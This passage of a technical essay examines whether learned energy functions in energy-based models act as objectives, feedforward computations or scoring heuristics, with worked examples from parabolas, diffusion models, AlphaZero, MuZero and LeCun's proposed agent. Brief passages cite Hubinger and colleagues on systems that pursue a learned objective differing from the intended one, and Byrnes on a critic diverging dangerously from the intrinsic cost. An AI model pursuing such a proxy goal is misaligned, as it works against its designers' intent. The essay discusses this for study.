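| αa | m | Output after 2 steps | After 3 steps | After many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16/7 | 1 | 1.32 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 4/3 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1/3 | 1 | 2.33 | Grows without limit |

In the last row the parabola is upside down, with its highest point at −1/3 and no lowest point. The search moves down one side and is passing through 1 when the programmer stops it. All four energies have the same training loss, and if the step size is also the same, nobody could distinguish them using the trained system's outputs from this start on this schedule.

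Hubinger and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose objective is to press the button and one whose objective is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives only when the lamp lights, so the data contain enough information to distinguish the two objectives, but selecting systems by their behavior doesn't use it. Similarly, the right answer in the parabola example's training data is 1, and a loss that depended on the energy around 1 would rule out m = 4/3.

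They also use the term suboptimality alignment for cases where an objective differs from the base objective but some limitation of the search still produces good behavior. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of matter in existence, and which mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. The parabola with m = 4/3 has the same structure, though it has no beliefs or desires, because a better search makes its answers worse.

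This happens in trained networks as well as in theory. In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (2019), Amos and Yarats fitted a simple curve by unrolling ten steps of gradient descent, and the learned energy didn't have its minima at the right answers. They remark that there was no reason why it should. An energy they trained with a sampling-based search, however, did have minima near the right answers. *NOVAS* (2020) notes that the loss in the gradient descent experiment was very low even though the energy didn't reflect the true curve, so the result looked more like ordinary regression. On another regression task in *LEO* (2021), unrolled training that started the search at zero gave energies with several minima, some of them away from the correct values. When training started the search at the correct answer, the energy only had to keep it there. All these tasks are small, so researchers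 could plot the energy and see what had gone wrong.

### Why random starts help

The problem in the parabola example came from training with one starting point and one schedule. Suppose training instead draws y₀ at random and keeps the step size and number of steps fixed. The output is m + (1 − αa)ⁿ(y₀ − m), and the loss is zero only if this equals 1 for every y₀. The output therefore can't depend on y₀, so (1 − αa)ⁿ = 0 and αa = 1. That leaves an output of m, so m = 1. The energy minimum is now at the right answer, and one step reaches it from any starting point.

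The same holds for any smooth energy over a single number y, not only for parabolas. Let f(y) be the point that one step from y reaches, and suppose N steps lead from every possible start to the right answer, 1. Then N + 1 steps from 1 must end at 1, because the first step leads to f(1) and the other N lead from there to 1. But the first N steps also lead from 1 back to 1, so the last step ends at f(1). Therefore f(1) = 1, and the slope of the energy at 1 is zero. No other point can have zero slope, since a search that started there would never leave. N steps also remove any small displacement from 1, which requires the curvature there to be 1/α. The right answer is therefore the energy's only minimum.

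The argument holds only if every start is possible and the loss is exactly zero, and neither is true in real training. Random starts cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the argument shows that random starts make training use the slope of the energy over a region, while a fixed start uses it only along one path.

Varying the number of steps has a similar effect on the parabola. If training switches between two steps and three, always starting from 0, both searches have to end at 1, which again happens only when αa = 1 and m = 1. Belanger and colleagues used a loss on every guess to make their searches reach good answers early. That loss would have the same effect here, since the search would have to reach 1 on its first step and stay there.

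Random step sizes help less in this respect. Suppose the step size α takes two values, one twice the other, and a is such that αa is 2/3 for the smaller and 4/3 for the larger. Two steps from 0 then leave one ninth of the distance to m in both cases, so m = 9/8 gives zero loss even though the minimum is still slightly misplaced. With random starts centered on 0 the outputs scatter, but for this value of a, m = 9/8 still gives the smallest average squared error. If the number of steps also alternates evenly between two and three, the best m falls to about 1.05. A varying step size does rule out an energy that works by a single well-judged jump, because the guesses land at different distances on both sides of the answer and the energy has to slope down toward it from all of them.

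Training that sends every start to the same place works badly when a question has several right answers. For the constraint x² + y² = 1 with x = 0, both 1 and −1 are right. The random start contains no information about which answer a training example will use, so under squared error the best output from any start is the average of the two, 0, which doesn't satisfy the constraint. Contrastive training could give both answers a low energy. Gladstone and colleagues had a similar problem when generating pictures from captions. Hundreds of different pictures can match a caption about a giraffe, and their models often produced blurred ones, which they attributed to several low-energy regions merging into one. The problem is milder in text, because their y is a probability distribution over the next word, which can give "mouse" and "bird" a probability of one half each.

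### What Gladstone and colleagues did

The training algorithm in the paper's main text starts from random noise, runs the descent, and scores only the final output, using cross-entropy for text and squared error for images.

The appendices show that this describes only some of the paper's models, which come in two variants, named S1 and S2 after the psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking. S2 models follow the algorithm. They take two or three steps, with the loss computed only after the last one, and the error passes back through the earlier steps. S1 models have a loss after every step and no error passes between steps, so training treats each step as a separate attempt to reach the right answer. Their step size is learned. They also receive a marker for the current step, so the network can compute a different energy function at each step. A model that does this isn't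 descending one fixed energy, and the argument about f(y) no longer applies to it. Many of the paper's comparisons of learning speed used S1 models, while the language experiments on extra computation used S2.

The S2 models have four more features, which Gladstone and colleagues say are needed to keep the energy smooth and well shaped. Training randomizes the step size and the number of steps. It adds random noise to each update, because otherwise the search would follow only the direct routes to the minimum and leave the energy poorly defined elsewhere. It also stores earlier guesses in a replay buffer and continues later searches from them, so that the energy gets some training near the end of long descents. With a fixed, short schedule, the loss constrains the energy only loosely, so each feature makes sense as a way to make the loss constrain more of it. The features matter even more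 because training became unstable with more than two or three steps, so it could not simply run each search to the minimum.

To find out which features mattered, they removed one at a time and tested the models on strings of brackets that have to close in the right order, a task unlike the training text. The figures below are percentage improvements in perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next piece of text) from extra computation. In the last column, the system also runs several searches and keeps the lowest-energy result.

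| Training | More steps | More steps and lowest-energy choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No added noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

When the step size was fixed in training, extra steps at inference made the predictions slightly worse, and when the number of steps was fixed, extra steps made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect if training on a fixed schedule shapes the energy only for that schedule. Removing either the noise or the replay buffer more than doubled the gain from extra steps alone, although the full combination did best when the system could also choose among several results. Gladstone and colleagues explain the noise result as a trade-off in which less exploration helps a single search but hurts the comparison between searches.

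These numbers support only limited conclusions. The paper defines gains from extra computation relative to the same model's performance at minimum computation, so a model may show a large percentage gain because it started out badly. The table gives one figure per configuration, on one task, and doesn't show how much that figure would vary between training runs. All the models began their searches from random noise, so the table doesn't test the effect of random starts, which were enough to put the minimum in the right place in the parabola example.

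Perplexity also doesn't show where the minimum is. It measures the outputs, and a descent can improve them for several steps while heading towards a minimum beyond the right answer, just as the output for the parabola with m = 4/3 improves from 0 to 2/3 to 1. The last column is better evidence of what the energy means, because there the system uses the energy's value to choose between results. For the full configuration, that choice raised the gain from 7.19 to 18.7, so the energy must contain some information about which result is better. Without the added noise, the same choice lowered the gain from 17.2 to 17.0, so the energy didn't help. Neither comparison shows whether the right answer has a lower energy than the wrong answers around it.

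## Is the energy only another way of writing a feedforward computation?

When the training loss depends only on a system's final answers, it constrains the energy so little that the energy might be mere notation. The mathematical case for this reading is good, because we can rewrite a feedforward network as an energy minimizer and a fixed number of descent steps as a feedforward network.

### Translating in both directions

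Take the squared-distance energy that LeCun and colleagues used for ordinary regression, and divide it by a step size α. For any network f, this gives

E(x, y) = ‖y − f(x)‖² / (2α)

The gradient with respect to y is (y − f(x))/α, so one descent step of size α from a first guess y₀ gives

y₁ = y₀ − α(y₀ − f(x))/α = f(x)

The first guess cancels out, so one step reaches f(x) from any starting point. Further steps change nothing because the gradient there is zero. The construction works for an image classifier, a language model or a network with random weights.

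Descent on this energy also still converges if a programmer changes the step size to any β between 0 and 2α, because each step multiplies the distance to f(x) by 1 − β/α. If a system fails when someone changes its schedule, it is probably a feedforward computation written as an energy, but it may be one even if it keeps working.

The quadratic energy adds nothing to the feedforward computation, because computing E(x, y) requires first computing f(x). Scoring a candidate takes as much computation as answering the question, and the score only measures how far the candidate is from an answer the network already has. The energy is zero at f(x) for every x, however hard the question, so it can't indicate uncertainty. Dai and Du treat this energy as a special case, and point out that a general energy can represent several complicated dependencies among the parts of an answer.

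Descent can be translated into layers just as mechanically. Each descent step runs y forward through the energy network, runs backward through the network to get the gradient, and subtracts a multiple of the gradient from y. This is equivalent to a block of layers with a skip connection (a path that carries the old y forward unchanged). The backward pass takes about as many layers as the forward pass, so three steps on a 12-layer energy network make a feedforward network of roughly 72 layers, which uses the same 12 sets of weights six times.

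*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) gives the general rule that running a block of L layers K times is the same as one pass through a network of depth K × L with shared weights. *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks* (2021) treats gradient descent as another repeated update and merges a network and its optimizer into a single model.

The result of a fixed number of descent steps can be explained without an energy, because the search uses only the gradient, which one block of layers computes. Someone given the 72 layers without explanation would correctly call them a deep network with shared weights.

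### Energies inside ordinary networks

Researchers have also started from standard networks and looked for energies that their layers descend. Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, did this for attention, the operation by which a transformer lets one token (a word or piece of a word) draw on others. Let z be the vector for the current token and hᵢ the vectors for the tokens it attends to. In simplified notation, an attention layer computes

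z_new = z + Σᵢ pᵢVhᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵀWhᵢ/T)

where V and W are learned matrices and T is a fixed number called the temperature. The weights pᵢ add up to one and are largest for the tokens that best match z. Ren and colleagues compare this with a quantity from physics, the Helmholtz free energy:

F(z) = −T log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − Whᵢ‖²/(2T))

F is low when z is close to at least some of the points Whᵢ. If z and all the Whᵢ have the same length ρ, then ‖z − Whᵢ‖² equals 2ρ² − 2zᵀWhᵢ. Up to a constant, F is then −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵀWhᵢ/T), whose gradient is −ΣᵢpᵢWhᵢ. A descent step therefore adds a multiple of ΣᵢpᵢWhᵢ to z, which is the attention formula if V is a multiple of W. Dai and Du describe a similar, older result in which attention is one update of a modern Hopfield network, a memory that retrieves a stored pattern by lowering an energy.

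Both conditions matter. Some large transformers normalize the vectors they compare, so equal lengths are plausible. But if the lengths are only bounded by ρ, attention descends an upper bound on F, and Ren and colleagues prove that this bound curves downward everywhere. Its minima lie only where z reaches the length limit. Without that limit, it would generally have no minimum, like the upside-down parabola in the discussion of training.

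In real transformers, V also need not be a multiple of W. Ren and colleagues suggest that this freedom may let training find a better optimization path, but their suggestion assumes that the layer still minimizes F, which their theorem does not show in this case. Each layer also has its own weights and so its own F. Looped transformers, which repeat one layer, come closer to descending a single function.

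Ren and colleagues then used the free energy to design new attention layers and tested them in language models of 30 to 160 million parameters. Two versions based on faster forms of gradient descent, which build up momentum from earlier steps, learned faster than standard attention. A version based on Newton's method did worse, and a simplified form of it roughly matched standard attention. These results suggest that the free energy is a useful source of designs. They are weak evidence that trained transformers minimize it, because the momentum models kept V free and applied momentum to the feedforward blocks between attention layers, for which the paper derives no energy. Momentum might help any network that changes its vectors a little at a time.

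A closer match comes from deep equilibrium models, which apply one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing and return that fixed point. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, studied layers of the form

f(z) = Wᵀσ(Wz + Ux + b)

where σ is a function that never decreases, applied to each number separately. They proved that if W is not too large, the fixed point minimizes a convex function φ (one shaped like a bowl), although nobody wrote φ into the network. Each application of the layer is a proximal step: it returns the point u that minimizes φ(u) + ½‖u − z‖², and so lowers φ without moving far from z.

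The layer f(z) = z/2 + 1 is a simple example. Its hidden function is φ(u) = ½(u − 2)², because φ(u) + ½(u − z)² is smallest at u = (z + 2)/2. Applied repeatedly from 0, the layer returns 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The toy system at the start made the same guesses by gradient descent on (y − 2)². The same arithmetic is a layer, a gradient step on one energy and a proximal step on another, and you can't tell from the numbers which description somebody had in mind.

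Xie and colleagues also proved that any feedforward network can be put in this form without changing its output by making it at least twice as wide. So after some rescaling, every layer of every feedforward network lowers some convex function. But the function differs from layer to layer, and several proximal steps in a row are usually not equivalent to a proximal step on any one function.

Researchers found an exact objective for an equilibrium model that repeats a block of one or two layers. For blocks with more layers, they say only that the fixed point can "loosely" be treated as a minimizer. The models they tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had five layers, so the exact result doesn't cover them. One of these models classified 87.4% of the images correctly, compared with 82.7% for an ordinary network of the same size.

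The theory does give an objective for deeper blocks in the limit where each layer barely changes its input. Close to that limit, accuracy without extra regularization fell to 58.4%, perhaps because each iteration changed so little that 20 were too few. So the exact objectives exist only in special cases, which don't include the best-performing networks.

### When an update rule follows an energy

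All these conditions arise because an update that follows the gradient of an energy must have a symmetric Jacobian. Suppose v(y) is the update that a system applies at y. If v is minus the gradient of a smooth energy E, then changing y₂ affects the first component of v exactly as much as changing y₁ affects the second, since both effects equal −∂²E/∂y₁∂y₂ and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The same holds for every pair of components, so the table of these effects, called the Jacobian of v, is symmetric. Conversely, if a smooth update is defined on the whole space and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, then it is minus the gradient of some energy.

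The layers of Xie and colleagues have the Jacobian WᵀDW, which is always symmetric because D, the matrix of the slopes of σ, is diagonal. An ordinary layer σ(Wz + Ux + b) has the Jacobian DW, which usually isn't symmetric. For attention on a single token, the Jacobian is VCWᵀ/T, where C is the covariance matrix of the hᵢ under the weights pᵢ. Since C is symmetric, the Jacobian is symmetric when V is a multiple of W, but generally not when V is free. In a block of two layers, each layer's output feeds the other, but in a longer block each layer feeds only the next, and the last feeds the first.

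In most language models, the free-energy reading fails the same test when all the tokens are updated together, because a token attends only to earlier tokens. Changing an early token alters a later token's update, but changing the later token doesn't affect the earlier one's update. The Jacobian of the joint update is therefore asymmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any energy, even if V is a multiple of W. Each token can lower its own free energy only while the others stay fixed.

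An update can fail the test and still look like minimization. Take

v = (−y₁ − y₂, y₁ − y₂)

Raising y₂ by 1 changes the first component of v by −1, while raising y₁ by 1 changes the second by +1, so v is not the gradient of any energy. On the circle of radius 1, v has a component of exactly 1 along the counterclockwise path at every point. If v were minus the gradient of an energy, that energy would fall by 2π over one lap, but it must return to its starting value because the lap ends where it began.

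Even so, the updates converge to a single point. With a step size of 0.5, a start at (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0.25) and so on, spiralling in to zero. The squared length ‖y‖² halves at every step, so an observer who recorded it might conclude that the system was minimizing it.

That conclusion is wrong in two ways. First, ‖y‖² is not the only quantity that falls steadily. With small enough steps y₁² + 3y₂² does too, and the two rank points differently. The point (0, 0.8) has a lower ‖y‖² than (1, 0) but a higher y₁² + 3y₂². Second, neither quantity has to fall once something interferes with the system. Suppose someone holds y₂ at 1 and starts y₁ at 0. The first component of the update is now −y₁ − 1, so y₁ moves to −1 and stops there, and ‖y‖² rises from 1 to 2. A system that descended ‖y‖² would have left y₁ at 0, where ‖y‖² is lowest while y₂ is 1. Gradient descent with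 small steps keeps lowering its energy when someone fixes part of y, because the free components still follow the energy's gradient with respect to them.

So "some quantity falls while the system runs" is a much weaker claim than "the system descends this quantity". For any process that settles at a single point, even the squared distance to that point has its minimum in the right place. Dai and Du write that a general equilibrium model computes a point that is not the minimum of any energy. Taken literally this can't be right, since the squared distance always supplies one, but it is right about energies whose gradient the layer follows. (They also note that a layer which takes gradient steps has its fixed points wherever the gradient is zero, and these include maxima and saddle points as well as minima.)

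### Diffusion models with and without an energy

Diffusion models let researchers compare networks that learn an energy with networks that learn only the direction of each update. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it with each update. The network usually outputs the update direction or something equivalent. This direction is called the score in the theory, and is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the score is enough to generate images. But a programmer can instead have the network output an energy, differentiate it to get the score, and train with the same loss.

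An ordinary diffusion model nearly follows the gradient of an energy at each noise level, but not exactly. The true score is a gradient, so training pushes the learned score toward being one without forcing it to be. *Generative diffusion models for lattice field theory* (2026) splits the training error into the error in the gradient part of the learned score and the size of a remainder that is not the gradient of any energy. Perfect training would remove the remainder, but in practice a small one survives, so adding up the score along two routes between the same two points can give two different energy differences.

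In 2021 Salimans and Ho tested whether requiring a real energy would make the images worse. *Memory in Plain Sight* (2023), a survey, gives their energy, which with y for the noisy image and t for the noise level is

E(y, t) = ‖y − f(y, t)‖² / (2σ(t))

where σ(t) is a scale that depends on the noise level. This looks almost the same as the one-step energy above, but here f takes the candidate y as its input. The network f tries to clean up the candidate, and the energy measures how much it would change it. Differentiating gives the usual denoising direction plus a term for how f itself varies with y, and the extra term guarantees a true gradient. According to the survey, the constraint did not hurt image quality.

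Later assessments are less favorable. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) says that diffusion models that learn energies have so far been noticeably worse than unconstrained ones. Dai and Du say that models that learn energies need an extra backward pass and produce results of comparable, but not better, quality. *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) suggests that the gap may come mainly from the choice of architecture. That is plausible, because there are many ways to turn a network's output into an energy. *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models* (2025) notes that this choice can affect training, and that the network needs smooth activation functions because its output is differentiated. Still, anyone who wants only good images has little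 reason to learn an energy.

The energy is useful for combining models. Energies for separate requirements can be added, and a low total means an answer does well on all of them. Adding scores is less reliable because a diffusion model works with images at many noise levels, and adding two models' scores at one noise level doesn't give the score of the combined distribution with noise added. Du and colleagues studied this in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), and Dai and Du reproduce a simple two-dimensional example. The ordinary diffusion sampler recovered neither a product nor a mixture of two models, while a sampler that used the energies recovered both.

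That sampler corrects its errors by comparing energies. In the simplest version, it proposes a move and accepts it if the energy falls. If the energy rises by d, it accepts the move with probability exp(−d), so it accepts a rise of 1 about 37% of the time. This requires the difference between two energies, which a network that outputs only directions doesn't supply. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the arguments for learning an energy as compelling on these grounds, and the approach as comparatively underexplored.

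*Rapid and Safe Trajectory Planning over Diverse Scenes through Diffusion Composition* (2025) adds that combining several score networks can produce an update that isn't the gradient of any energy function and can make planning unstable. A sum of exact gradients with fixed weights is always a gradient, so when the weights are fixed, the missing energy function must be due to errors already present in the separate networks.

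A model can also compare energies to choose the best of several answers, or to stop once an answer looks good enough. Gladstone and colleagues emphasize both uses, and point out that diffusion models need a separate verifier for them. In their experiments, energy-based transformers removed noise from images better than diffusion transformers did, and with fewer passes through the network. But the two kinds of model were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an energy.

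Even a diffusion model that outputs an energy has a different energy at each noise level, so it doesn't descend a single function from start to finish. Dai and Du describe a newer method, Equilibrium Matching, which doesn't give the network the noise level, so the same energy must be used for the whole descent. Programmers can then change the step size and number of steps after training.

### When the rewriting is trivial

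Rewriting a feedforward computation as an energy is trivial when the answer has to be computed before the energy. Suppose one network returns 1, another returns −1, and each is rewritten as the squared distance from its answer. Each energy records only one answer, so their sum is lowest at 0, which neither network returned. The energy (y² − 1)², by contrast, is low at both 1 and −1. Adding a second energy that is high for positive y and low for negative y gives a sum that is low near −1, which meets both requirements. This works because the first energy kept information about −1, even though a search using that energy alone might have returned only 1.

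A learned energy can add no predictive power even if it doesn't contain a finished answer. If a system always takes the same number of steps from the same start, and nothing else uses the energy's value, we can predict its outputs just as well by treating it as the equivalent stack of layers. This was true of the four parabolas that gave the same output after two steps.

Rewriting an energy as a feedforward computation stops being trivial when the same energy gives good results in computations that training didn't include, such as completing an answer when part of it is fixed, or meeting an added requirement. Each of these computations could still be written as a feedforward network, but each would need a new network. Dai and Du give an example with three conditions that can each take ten values. A single direct model has to learn from enough of the 1,000 combinations, whereas separate energies,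 one for each condition, need to cover only 30 cases, provided the conditions are suitably independent.

The one-step construction also obscures the fact that an energy can be easier to specify than a solver. Writing a Sudoku solver that way requires a network f that already solves Sudoku, whereas an energy that counts repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes is easy to write. Gladstone and colleagues make the same argument about mazes, where checking a path is much easier than finding one.

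In the bracket test, extra computation hardly helped their own model trained with a fixed step size, so the feedforward reading fits that model well. The reading fits less well for their model trained with a fixed number of steps, because its energy could be used to pick out better answers that longer descents didn't reach.

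## Is the energy a scoring heuristic?

An energy function that can identify the better of two answers looks like a scoring heuristic, an estimate of success by some other standard. If it is one, the goal must be something other than the energy. The difference is easy to see in game-playing programs, because the rules of the game determine who has won.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules score each finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For an unfinished position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a value v, which predicts the final score z, and the training loss includes the squared error (z − v)². If v is 0.8 and the game ends in a loss, this error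 is 3.24, and training lowers the network's values for similar positions.

The network also suggests moves, and both outputs guide a hand-written tree search that simulates many ways the game might continue. The search uses v when a simulation stops at an unfinished position and the score from the rules when it reaches the end of the game.

The search values each move by averaging the results of its simulations. Suppose the first ten simulations of a move stop at positions that the network values at 0.8, while the best alternative averages 0.2. The next six simulations search deeper and all end in defeat, which scores −1. The average falls to (8 − 6)/16, or 0.125, so the move now looks worse than the alternative. The actual defeats have outweighed the network's estimates, even though its parameters haven't changed.

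Silver and colleagues expect the network to make errors, but they point out that averaging tends to cancel them, whereas the alpha-beta search in traditional chess programs carries the largest errors up to the final decision. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) describes what AlphaZero learns as "a board-quality heuristic to guide search", which seems right. But according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), searching improves AlphaZero's play only if its value estimates are accurate enough.

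Changing the rules would make the heuristic differ from the goal. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explores alternative rule sets for chess. If a programmer made stalemate a win for the side that forces it but kept the old network, simulations that ended in stalemate would get the new score immediately. The network would keep valuing unfinished positions by the old rules until someone retrained it.

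So winning is the goal, and v is an estimate used to pursue it. But AlphaZero acts on v much of the time. If the network consistently overvalued queens, the program would protect its queen even when doing so lost the game, unless a simulation ran far enough to find the loss. Someone watching a few of those games might reasonably conclude that it wanted to keep its queen.

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does not use the game's rules inside its search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero predicts what each move leads to with a learned model, and that its search always uses the network's value, even after the game has ended. The search can therefore continue past checkmate, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value there. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) measured the errors of these values in 500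 games and found that the values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end. Checking this required the real results, which MuZero's search cannot access.

This hardly affects MuZero in Go. It played as well as a version with a perfect simulator, even when its searches were about 100 times as long as those in training. On Atari video games, longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

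If a score is a heuristic only when the running program can check it against the real standard, AlphaZero's value network is a heuristic and MuZero's isn't. That would be odd, since both networks learn to predict how the game will end. MuZero's search does correct its network's values in a weaker way. When the network values a position at 0.8 but gives low values to the positions a few moves later, the low values pull down the search's average for the original position. A simple energy minimizer, by contrast, computes one energy for a given x and y, and no later result can revise it.

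### LeCun's intrinsic cost and critic

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that would contain both a fixed standard and a learned estimate of it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a cost module that outputs a single number for the agent's level of discomfort. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) call this number "energy". One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and can't learn. It covers such things as damage to the agent or violations of hard-coded constraints. The other part, the critic, is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost.

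A third module, the actor, searches for actions with a low estimated future cost. Suppose it can simulate three steps ahead and relies on the critic for everything after that.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost of three steps | Critic's prediction for later | Estimated total | Actual later cost | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The actor chooses plan B because its estimated total is lower, and the agent ends up with a cost of 14 when it could have had 4. The critic made a mistake, and the system contains what it needs to discover part of it. A memory module stores the costs that the agent actually incurs, and the critic can learn from those records. (The agent never finds out what plan A would have cost.)

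Meta AI describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimizing the intrinsic cost over the long run, which would make the critic a heuristic like AlphaZero's value network. But the actor minimizes an estimate of that long-run cost, and Byrnes has argued that the intrinsic cost and the critic can diverge dangerously. The intrinsic cost is also an imperfect check during planning, because the agent applies it to future states predicted by a learned world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a fall will do no damage, the intrinsic cost of the predicted state will be low.

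The critic may also do more than predict. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) lists the trainable cost as a predictor of intrinsic cost, but adds that it "implements subgoals" and is configurable. For example, a user might ask a robot to fetch a cup, and another module might set the trainable cost high until the robot reaches the kitchen. During the errand, that cost works like an instruction rather than a forecast of damage to the robot, so it would be wrong to call it a mistaken estimate of discomfort.

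All this describes a proposal, not a working agent. Meta AI lists training the critic among the parts researchers still had to work out.

### The energy as a verifier

Most energy-based predictors have no intrinsic cost and no equivalent of the rules of chess. When one predicts the next word of a sentence, the running system has no access to the correct word, so the energy is its only measure of quality.

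Gladstone and colleagues nevertheless call the energy a verifier. They expect a model that learns to check answers to generalize better, for the same reason that a path through a maze is easier to check than to find. Their procedure for using the energy in this way, which they label Algorithm 2, works as follows:

1. Draw M random starting guesses.
2. Run N steps of gradient descent on the energy from each one.
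3. Compute the energy of each of the M results.
4. Return the result with the lowest energy.

The algorithm uses the energy's gradient to shape every candidate, then uses the energy's value to choose among them. Gladstone and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In their model, a single network both generates and verifies, which they consider a strength because separate generators learn to exploit the weaknesses of separate verifiers.

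"Verifier" is a generous word for this, because the check isn't independent of what it checks. Someone checking a path through a maze compares it with walls whose positions don't depend on the checker. Algorithm 2 compares each candidate using a learned function that has already pulled the candidate toward its own low points. If the energy is too low in some region, descent may carry a guess there, and the final comparison will then favor it.

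For example, in their own results, models trained on little data gained very little from choosing the best of ten candidates instead of the best of two, and their predictions sometimes got worse. They suggest that the model had found an "adversarial sample", meaning a low-energy answer that is bad. If one candidate in twenty is a bad answer with a very low energy, and the algorithm returns such an answer whenever one appears, it will do so about 10% of the time with two candidates and about 40% of the time with ten.

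The problem shrank as the models saw more data. Over training, the benefit of picking the lowest-energy result from five candidates grew from 4–8% to 10–14%, as one would expect of an estimate that gets more accurate. Other explanations are possible, since Gladstone and colleagues didn't report what, if anything, the bad low-energy answers had in common.

The lowest-energy rule also appears in *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* by Malloy, Rajput and colleagues (2026). They trained an energy-based transformer with 191 million parameters to answer multiple-choice science questions, and their algorithms return the candidate answer with the lowest energy. In the experiments, however, the system adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate and returns the one with the highest sum, so the reported accuracies don't test selection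 by energy.

Malloy and colleagues use the energies to decide how long to search. A separate program stores 20 questions and whether the model answered each one correctly after different numbers of steps. For a new question, the program compares the current pattern of energies and the question's wording with the stored ones. It then either chooses a number of steps in advance or decides after each step whether to stop. On the easier of two question sets, both methods answered 58% correctly, against 55% for the best fixed number of steps. This is weak evidence for the approach, because they used 100 questions and chose each method's settings from 450 configurations by testing them on those same questions.

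The stopping program can end the descent while the energy is still falling, because stopping at that point gave a correct answer in similar cases. Here the running system uses the energy as evidence about correctness, and something other than the energy determines how much weight that evidence gets.

### A belief or a preference?

Gladstone and colleagues describe the energy as an unnormalized likelihood, a measure of probability that hasn't been scaled to make the total equal one. That sounds more like a belief about which answer is right than a preference for giving it. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what happens when they don't match the world. If it isn't raining, my belief that it's raining is false, while my desire for rain is just unfulfilled.

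A model that labels mushrooms might give one photograph an energy of 1 for "edible" and 3 for "poisonous". If these energies are negative log-probabilities up to a constant, "edible" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "poisonous", so the probabilities are 88% and 12%.

Someone who treats these numbers as beliefs can combine them with a loss for each mistake. Suppose the loss is 100 for eating a poisonous mushroom and 1 for throwing away an edible one. The expected loss is then about 12 for eating the mushroom and about 0.88 for throwing it away, so throwing it away is the better choice. The energies haven't changed, but they now serve only as information, and the losses supply the preference.

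A plain energy minimizer can't take into account how harmful a mistake would be, so it returns "edible" whatever is at stake. We can describe it as estimating that the mushroom is probably edible and aiming to give the most probable label, or as preferring the label "edible" for this photograph. Both descriptions predict the same output. The energy would be a belief if it were part of a larger system that could use the same energy for different purposes.

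Calling the energy a "likelihood" may also overstate what training produces. As the discussion of unrolled training showed, a loss on the final answer doesn't fix the energy's values, so an energy difference of 2 isn't guaranteed to mean a probability ratio of 7.4. In the language models, y is a probability distribution and so already a belief about the next word. The energy scores that distribution, so it is closer to an assessment of the belief than to the belief itself.

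An energy learned from human behavior can easily serve either role. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) learns an energy from expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which makes the experts' actions as probable as possible under the model. It then uses the energy as a cost function for controlling a machine. *Trajectory Prediction with Latent Belief Energy-Based Model* (2021) also learns a cost function, but uses it to predict where things will move and describes it as capturing "expert beliefs".

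Suppose all the demonstrations come from drivers who exceed the speed limit. The learned energy function will assign low energy to speeding, which correctly predicts what those drivers do. A car that minimizes the same function will speed, and anyone who wanted a law-abiding car will say the cost function is wrong. Whether the function counts as wrong depends on whether it is used to predict drivers or to control a car.

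### The objection from frozen weights

The best examples of scoring heuristics so far come from systems that have something else to check the score against. Most energy minimizers have no such check. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, the right answers are no longer available, and the descent loop only lowers E, so the running system has no way to correct E. According to this objection, calling E a heuristic describes only what its designers hoped for.

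Suppose two teams end up with identical weights and attach identical descent loops. One team trained E to estimate how good an answer is, while the other treats a low value of E as the definition of a good answer. Their systems use the same mechanism and will always give the same outputs. If "heuristic" and "objective" are names for different kinds of mechanism, the same label must apply to E in both systems, even though the teams view it differently.

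Designers can build a correction into the running system. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) does this for a planner whose main score is the distance between the predicted outcome and the goal in a learned world model's internal representation. This distance can be low even for plans that end in the wrong state. The planner therefore decodes the predicted outcome into a description of the physical state, compares that with the goal, and adds ten times the mismatch to the score. If two plans score 0.2 and 0.5 and their mismatches are 0.3 and 0.01, the totals are 3.2 and 0.6, so the planner chooses the second plan.

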